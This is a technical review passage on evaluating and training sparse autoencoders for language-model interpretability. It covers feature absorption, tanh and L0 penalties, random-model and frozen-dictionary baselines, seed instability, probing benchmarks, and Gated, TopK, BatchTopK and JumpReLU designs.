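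Absorption is the clearest evidence against using the training loss as a proxy for dictionary quality. Of two dictionaries with identical reconstructions, the one with gaps in its general latents has the lower loss. Changing λ does not solve the problem, because Chanin and colleagues found that denser SAEs miss fewer examples but fire on more wrong ones. A different design can help, as Matryoshka SAEs did in SAEBench, so absorption is not an objection to every SAE. But it makes any single latent risky to use as a detector for something like deception, where a few missed cases could matter a great deal.

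### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's experiment with a tanh penalty is an early case in which better metrics came with worse features. The February 2024 notes give the penalty on an activation x as

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

where A sets the slope near zero and B sets how quickly the penalty levels off. With A = 5 and B = 1, an activation of 0.1 costs almost the same as under an L1 penalty with λ = 5. An activation of 10 costs 5 instead of 50, and raising it further costs practically nothing. The penalty should therefore discourage marginal activations without shrinking strong ones.

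Anthropic found that these SAEs recovered more of the language-model loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to latents that fired very often. The most frequent ones fired on more than 10% of tokens, considerably more than under L1. Neither varying A and B over a wide range nor making several small changes to the architecture fixed the problem.

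Such latents are easy to miss in the average L0. Fifty latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add only 5 to it, although several of them will be active on almost every token. They are easy to see in a feature density histogram, so the histogram is worth checking after any change to the penalty.

One possible explanation is that L1's penalty on strong activations, which causes shrinkage, also keeps latents from firing too often. Anthropic rejected the simplest version of this idea. If it were right, a large enough tanh penalty should have removed the frequent latents, but it did not.

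By August, using a newer training method, Anthropic found about as many high-frequency latents with the tanh penalty as with other SAE variants, and these latents were roughly as easy to interpret. The original problem may therefore have come from an interaction between the penalty and the old training settings.

The metrics that improved in February were L0 and loss recovered, so this episode is evidence against judging a new penalty by the sparsity-reconstruction curve, not against the training loss.

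### Good scores on random transformers

An SAE can also find interpretable latents in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues (2023) ran their shuffled-weights control only on a one-layer transformer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran similar controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

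They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models and on several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. A control model received a fresh random vector for every token, so even repeated tokens had unrelated vectors.

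For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens would activate them. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart for small models. Reconstruction quality was also often similar, so a low reconstruction error is no evidence that latents reflect anything the model has learned.

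The structure may come from the text. If an input vector is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients but new feature directions. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear layers also produced activations that an SAE could represent sparsely, even from inputs with no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect explains the results for Pythia.

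Heap and colleagues did find one simple measurement that separated trained models from randomised ones, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as latents came to represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it was generally lower, because their latents tended to fire on only one or a few tokens.

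A researcher worried about this failure should therefore count the latents that only detect a single word, especially in later layers. Training one SAE on a randomised copy of the model gives a baseline for that count and for any automated score.

These results mainly count against automated interpretability scores. They have little bearing on how researchers normally use the loss, which is to compare SAEs trained on the same activations. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from randomised ones. They cite a study of chess transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained models. Simon and Zou could also distinguish trained from shuffled weights using labelled protein concepts.

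### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies a similar test to the SAE instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, the columns stay at their random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each column can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
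- With a frozen encoder, the directions that activate the latents stay random, and only the thresholds and decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Sparse probing uses the best single latent for each concept. Where the researchers tried two ways of choosing the random directions, the table shows results for the one from their main comparison.

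| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were nearly the same for the fully trained SAE (0.90) and the soft-frozen one (0.88). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

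The word "match" is too strong, especially for reconstruction. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the trained one, so its error is 45% higher. By comparison, Anthropic adopts changes for a 1% improvement in loss. In 30 comparisons across two designs, three layers and five frozen variants, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and was significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Reconstruction was therefore the most reliable of these measures for detecting that part of an SAE had not been trained.

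The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such columns have almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but a column can carry useful information without being that close. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

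The frozen decoder scores well on probing because probing depends on when latents fire, which the trained encoder determines. Chanin's shuffled decoder also passed this test. A frozen encoder benefits from the size of the dictionary, because the best of more than 70,000 random directions will often be useful for a given concept.

The RAVEL scores are hard to interpret at the other two layers tested, where every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages success at changing one attribute with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5.

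The synthetic tests in the same study are stronger evidence against using reconstruction to judge a dictionary, but they are unusually hard. The data had 20 active features out of 3,200, in only 100 dimensions. The compressed-sensing formula given earlier requires about 550 dimensions to guarantee recovery, even when the dictionary is known. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. When frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

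Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, and there reconstruction was a good guide. At an L0 of 20, the order was the same for both measures:

| Design | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Matryoshka SAEs ranked last here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they recovered the features best. The two teams measured recovery differently and probably used different training settings, so the ranking of designs may depend on such choices.

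The frozen baselines are stronger evidence against the quality tests than against the loss. As a check, a researcher citing a probing or interpretability score can train the three frozen versions with the same data and settings and report how far the real SAE exceeds them on each measure. In this study, each run took about 12 hours on one A100 processor.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

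If an SAE recovers the model's own features, two runs with different random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. It paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160m, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

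The latents found by different SAE runs are better described as a stable core that most runs find, plus a large remainder that depends on the seed, than as different but equally correct samples of a much larger set of features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. Random sampling from a common pool can't explain this, because a 42% overlap between pairs would then leave only about 1% of a run's latents missing from all eight other runs.

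Latents found in more seeds had higher automated interpretability scores on average, but many found in only one seed also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.87, although the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. Each run therefore misses some interpretable latents.

Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the instability comes from stopping early. A larger dictionary or a higher k reduced the overlap. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, even after controlling for sparsity. Earlier studies of L1 SAEs found that more than 90% of latents were shared, though in smaller dictionaries.

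Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local minima of the loss. A low loss therefore does not identify a particular dictionary, and two runs with practically the same loss may produce different features for the same layer. This limits what the loss can measure and, more importantly, undermines the hope that one SAE could list all of a model's features. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

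Anyone planning to rely on a particular latent can train a second SAE with a different seed and check whether it contains a closely matching latent. A match does not prove that the latent is good, because absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights and can easily affect both runs in the same way.

### Weak results on practical tasks

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with quality scores by testing whether SAEs help with a task that matters for its own sake. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this with probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collecting 113 yes-or-no datasets on topics from grammar to whether a headline made the front page.

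Their SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods worked directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on test data.

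With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Plain logistic regression did at least as well as SAE probes when some labels were wrong, and often did better when the test data differed from the training data.

Testing a latent on translations or paraphrases is a quick way to find out whether it represents a concept or a particular wording. For example, one latent that appeared to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On French translations, its AUC was only 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

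Weak baselines also explain some earlier successes of SAE probes. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for probes that used each latent's highest activation over a whole passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with classifiers that used only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of 60 datasets. The SAE probes did better on 8.7% when compared with a stronger classifier that also used the whole passage.

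SAEs did help the researchers notice problems in their data. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical in a standard dataset, and another showed that human and AI texts in a second dataset tended to end with different characters. Logistic regression could find both problems too, but starting from latents that already had descriptions was easier.

Results on steering have been similarly disappointing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark whose title includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". It also cites a March 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

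The best reply is that these comparisons favour the alternatives, because logistic regression can learn any direction in the activations once it has labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might therefore give only a mild advantage. SAEs should be most useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, and comparing classifiers trained on labelled data does not test this use. The results are still good evidence against using an SAE when the concept is known and labels are available.

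Comparing SAEs with another method can't show whether a lower-loss SAE would have done better, but two of Kantamneni and colleagues' other findings are more relevant. Dictionary width made relatively little difference to probing, although wider dictionaries normally reconstruct better. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, most of which improved on the original trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

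## Replacing the L1 penalty with other ways to set sparsity

Many researchers no longer tune an L1 coefficient. One reason is shrinkage, which worsens the reconstruction even when the dictionary is good. The other is that λ controls L0 only indirectly, so anyone who wants a particular L0 has to search for the right λ separately at each layer.

The search for λ takes many training runs when the collection of SAEs is large. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers all 272 layers of seven language models, with two SAEs for each layer. Trying six values of λ at every layer would take 1,632 training runs. *Qwen-Scope* sets L0 directly, so each of its 544 SAEs needs only one run.

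### Gated SAEs

An encoder has to decide which latents are active and estimate how strong they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the L1 penalty is necessary for the first job but only causes bias in the second. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

$$\boldsymbol\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol\pi>0]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

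The first line computes a gate value for each latent. The second line activates a latent only if its gate value is positive, and calculates its strength separately. To save parameters, the two weight matrices share their directions and differ only by a learned scaling factor for each latent.

The step from "off" to "on" has no useful slope, so the loss cannot simply count open gates. It has three terms:

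$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol\pi)\|_1+\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{gate}}\|_2^2$$

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as activations and a frozen copy of the decoder. The last two terms together are an ordinary L1 loss for the gates. In the earlier example of an isolated latent with an input of 10 at λ = 5, the gate value still shrinks to 7.5, but only its sign matters, so the strength can be exactly 10.

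Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. They kept their advantage even when the L1 SAEs were given 50% more latents to account for the extra compute that Gated SAEs use for the second reconstruction. But Gated SAEs still use λ to set sparsity, so reaching a chosen L0 still takes a sweep over λ.

### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

A TopK SAE sets L0 directly. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder reconstructs the input vector from those k. The loss is just the squared error, so no penalty shrinks the active latents below the values that reconstruct the input best. In practice, researchers usually add a small term for dead latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual settings: the term uses 512 dead latents to reconstruct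 the remaining error and has a weight of 1/32.

Fixing k also makes scaling laws easier to read, because any fall in the loss is a fall in reconstruction error. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute removed about 18% of the normalised MSE above a floor of 0.09. They fitted a second law to SAEs trained until they stopped improving, with n latents:

$$\begin{aligned}L(n,k)=\;&\exp(-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n)\\&+\exp(-1.32-0.085\ln k)\end{aligned}$$

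Only the first exponential depends on n, the number of latents. Increasing n tenfold reduces that term by about 31% at k = 32 and by 40% at k = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, the predicted error is 0.42, and nearly half of that would remain no matter how large the dictionary became. The law fails when k approaches the number of dimensions.

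An autoencoder with ten times as many latents took about 4.5 times as many tokens to train to convergence. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at k = 32.

Gao and colleagues thought it was probably not ideal to give every token exactly k latents. BatchTopK instead fixes only the average number of latents per token. With a batch of 4,096 vectors and k = 32, it keeps the 131,072 largest activations in the whole batch. Bussmann and colleagues found that some vectors used a single latent and others more than 80. The marker at the start of a text, which carries little information, used very few.

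A trained SAE's output for one input should not depend on the other inputs in the batch, so after training BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold. This threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. L0 on new text can then differ from k, so L0 is worth measuring on that text.

BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both models, but on Gemma it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16, the sparsest setting. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they expected it to be similar to TopK's because the designs are so close.

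A sparsity coefficient is still implicit in these designs. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats the limit on active latents as a constraint, which is mathematically equivalent to adding a penalty for each active latent. This penalty differs for every vector in TopK and is the same across the whole batch in BatchTopK. Choosing k sets the number of latents allowed and leaves training to determine the penalty, instead of setting the penalty through λ and observing how many latents are active.

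Removing the L1 term doesn't prevent absorption either. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 perpendicular features, one of which could fire only alongside another. Absorption still occurred for that pair. This makes sense because representing both features with one latent leaves room for another within the limit set by k.

### JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty

A JumpReLU latent has its own learned threshold θ. If the encoder's value for the latent (its pre-activation) exceeds θ, the latent passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents:

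$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

For an isolated latent with input a, staying on adds λ to the loss and switching off adds a², so the best threshold is √λ. A λ of 6.25 gives a threshold of 2.5, the same as an L1 penalty with λ = 5, but an input of 10 now gives an activation of 10 instead of 7.5.

L0 has no slope for a single vector, but its average over many vectors does change smoothly as a threshold moves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of the average loss:

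$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\,\big|\,\pi_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here πᵢ is the pre-activation, dᵢ is the decoder column, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold θᵢ. The first term in the brackets is the error added by dropping borderline activations, and λ is the resulting reduction in the penalty. Training raises the threshold when λ is larger than the added error.

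Training estimates this slope from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds, so the rest of the SAE learns purely to reconstruct.

This form of JumpReLU still needs a sweep. Bussmann and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, which took coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a version that aims for a chosen L0, with the penalty

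$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{f}\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2$$

In this version, the target L0 sets the sparsity instead of λ. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, leave λ at 1 and set targets of 80 and 160. The printed formula applies the square to each vector, but the code may apply it to the batch average, so it is worth checking. Squaring for each vector also penalises variation in L0 between tokens, which would remove some of JumpReLU's flexibility.

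### Anthropic's January 2025 setup

Anthropic combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty and a third term to prevent dead latents. For an SAE that reconstructs its own input, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big)+\lambda_P\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-f_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

with c = 4 and λ_P = 0.000003. At c = 4, an activation of 0.5 already incurs 96% of the maximum penalty, so the tanh term is close to an L0 penalty. The tanh penalty had produced poor features in early 2024, but Anthropic was no longer seeing that problem.

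The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, penalises latents that do not fire. Its coefficient has to be tiny because nearly all latents are inactive on any one token. As printed, the term uses the activation fᵢ, which is zero for every inactive latent. The term could therefore lower a latent's threshold but could not directly raise its pre-activation. The name suggests that the code uses the pre-activation instead, which would allow the term to do both.

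Anthropic's notes give two values for λ_S, the coefficient to tune. One passage recommends "values of λ_S around 10", and a later one calls 20 a reasonable default. The coefficient rises linearly from zero over the whole run, so a run that ends at 20 averages 10, but the notes don't give this as an explanation. Decode Research's example configuration for the same setup uses 5. By the argument for isolated latents, coefficients of 5, 10 and 20 correspond to thresholds of about 2.2, 3.2 and 4.5. These differ enough that a short sweep is safer than picking a published value.

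The long rise in λ_S also means that the total loss can go up while the SAE is improving. Halfway through a run that ends at 20, for example, the coefficient is 10 and still increasing. Plotting the squared error and L0 separately avoids this problem.

Some of the other settings are also specific to this recipe, so combining them with settings from another recipe is risky. The activations have an average length of √n, as in the April 2024 recipe, and the window around each threshold is 2 units wide. *Jumping Ahead* uses a width of 0.001 for vectors with a mean squared length of 1. For 4,096-dimensional activations, that equals 0.064 in Anthropic's units, so Anthropic's window is about 30 times wider. Anthropic also lets the estimated slope train all the SAE's parameters, not just the thresholds.

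### Why the losses are not comparable

The table shows the ideal loss for one isolated latent with an input of 10. The coefficients for the L1, Gated and JumpReLU rows all give a threshold of 2.5.

| Design | What the researcher sets | Activation | Squared error | Other terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 43.75 |
| Gated | λ = 5, for the gates | 10 | 0 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
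| TopK or BatchTopK | k, if this latent is among those kept | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, L0 penalty | λ = 6.25 | 10 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | λ_S = 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Four of the five designs reconstruct the input perfectly, with losses from 0 to 43.75. The Gated SAE has the same loss as the L1 SAE even though it reconstructs the input better. Scoring every design by MSE plus five times its L1 would not help, because that score favours shrunken activations.

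The coefficients have different units too. If the activations double, an L1 coefficient has to double to have the same effect, but an L0 coefficient has to be four times as large, because the squared error quadruples while the count of active latents stays the same. For Anthropic's tanh penalty, λ_S has to be four times as large and c half as large. k doesn't have to change, so it is easier to copy from another model.

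To compare designs, researchers usually match L0 and look at the squared error or the increase in next-token loss.

### Better reconstruction, similar interpretability

In June 2024, Anthropic tested Gated and TopK SAEs against its standard L1 SAEs. Both had a clearly lower MSE at a given L0, although Anthropic had spent less effort tuning them. The team then checked whether their latents were easier to interpret than those of the L1 SAEs.

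The researchers rated 100 latents without knowing which run each came from. They scored each latent from 1 to 5 on how consistent its strongest examples were, and from 1 to 5 on how complex its concept was. A latent for the token "(" would get 1 for complexity, and one for "feelings of togetherness" would get 5. They found no discernible difference between the runs.

A sample of 100 is only large enough to detect large differences. If four runs contributed 25 latents each and the scores had a standard deviation of one point, a gap of less than about half a point between two runs could easily be chance. The team also left out weak activations, because their patterns differed between designs and would have revealed which design a latent came from. The comparison would therefore have missed any improvement in weak activations.

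An automated test on 200–250 latents from each of four runs gave a similar result. A Gated SAE with λ = 5 and a TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE with λ = 10, which had a lower L0 and a much higher MSE. Anthropic warned that the new designs' latents might be easier to predict simply because they have fewer weak activations.

The new designs also had more latents that fired often:

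| Run | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Many more latents fired on over 0.1% of tokens in the Gated SAE than in the L1 SAE, but slightly fewer fired on over 1%. Anthropic was not worried about the frequent latents in sparse runs. But at k = 100, dozens of latents fired on over 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable.

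Other blinded studies had similar results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters score 342 latents from Gated and L1 SAEs as 2 (interpretable), 1 (possibly interpretable) or 0 (not interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so any improvement was probably small. In *Jumping Ahead*, raters judged 405 latents from JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs and gave the three designs similar ratings.

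Shrinkage may explain some of TopK's advantage in reconstruction, since Anthropic had earlier noted that reducing it can improve reconstruction without changing the dictionary. But when Gao and colleagues kept an L1 SAE's decoder and active latents fixed and recalculated the best strengths for those latents, they closed only part of the gap with TopK. The two designs must also differ in which latents fire or in the directions of their decoder columns, though different directions aren't necessarily better features.

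Another explanation is that these comparisons used the better designs to reduce reconstruction error at the same L0, instead of reducing L0 at the same error. Fewer active latents are more likely to help a reader than a lower error. This would fit Anthropic's August 2024 results, in which the new variants beat the L1 SAE on interpretability at the same MSE.

A lower MSE at the same L0 is a good reason to choose a design if the goal is to account for more of the model's activity, but it is weak evidence that a typical latent will be easier to understand.

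### What researchers use now

JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK are all in current use. The largest recent JumpReLU collection is probably Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. Training used a squared penalty on deviations from the target L0 and a second penalty on latents that fire too often. The second penalty eliminated latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption.

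McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 and a wider dictionary improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. They also note that researchers still have no agreed measure of SAE quality.

The Qwen Team used TopK with k = 50 or 100 and reported negligibly few dead latents in almost all its SAEs. He et al. chose JumpReLU for another set of Qwen models. Two smaller studies use BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses it on a model that designs molecules, with k = 64 and no sparsity coefficient to tune.

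All the L0 targets given here are below the 200 or so that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for Gemma-2-2B.

Decode Research's guide to SAELens recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU over L1, Gated and TopK SAEs. It describes BatchTopK as easy to train and JumpReLU as possibly better but harder to train. It suggests training JumpReLU SAEs on at least two billion tokens when using the original L0 penalty. BatchTopK is therefore a sensible first choice for most new projects, with SAEs trained at several values of k and checked for decoder overlap as described earlier.

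L1 SAEs remain common as a baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both include them among the designs they compare. The latter trains L1 SAEs at six coefficients but needs only two settings, 80 and 160, for each of the other designs.

An L1 SAE is still a reasonable choice for reproducing or extending earlier work, since changing the design would make the results hard to compare. It is also good for learning because it has no thresholds, windows or auxiliary losses to set up. L1 SAEs were also more consistent across random seeds than TopK SAEs, and they recovered synthetic features best when feature strengths varied very widely. Anyone who already has a well-studied L1 dictionary can remove much of the shrinkage by recalculating the strengths of its active latents, without having to interpret a new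 set.
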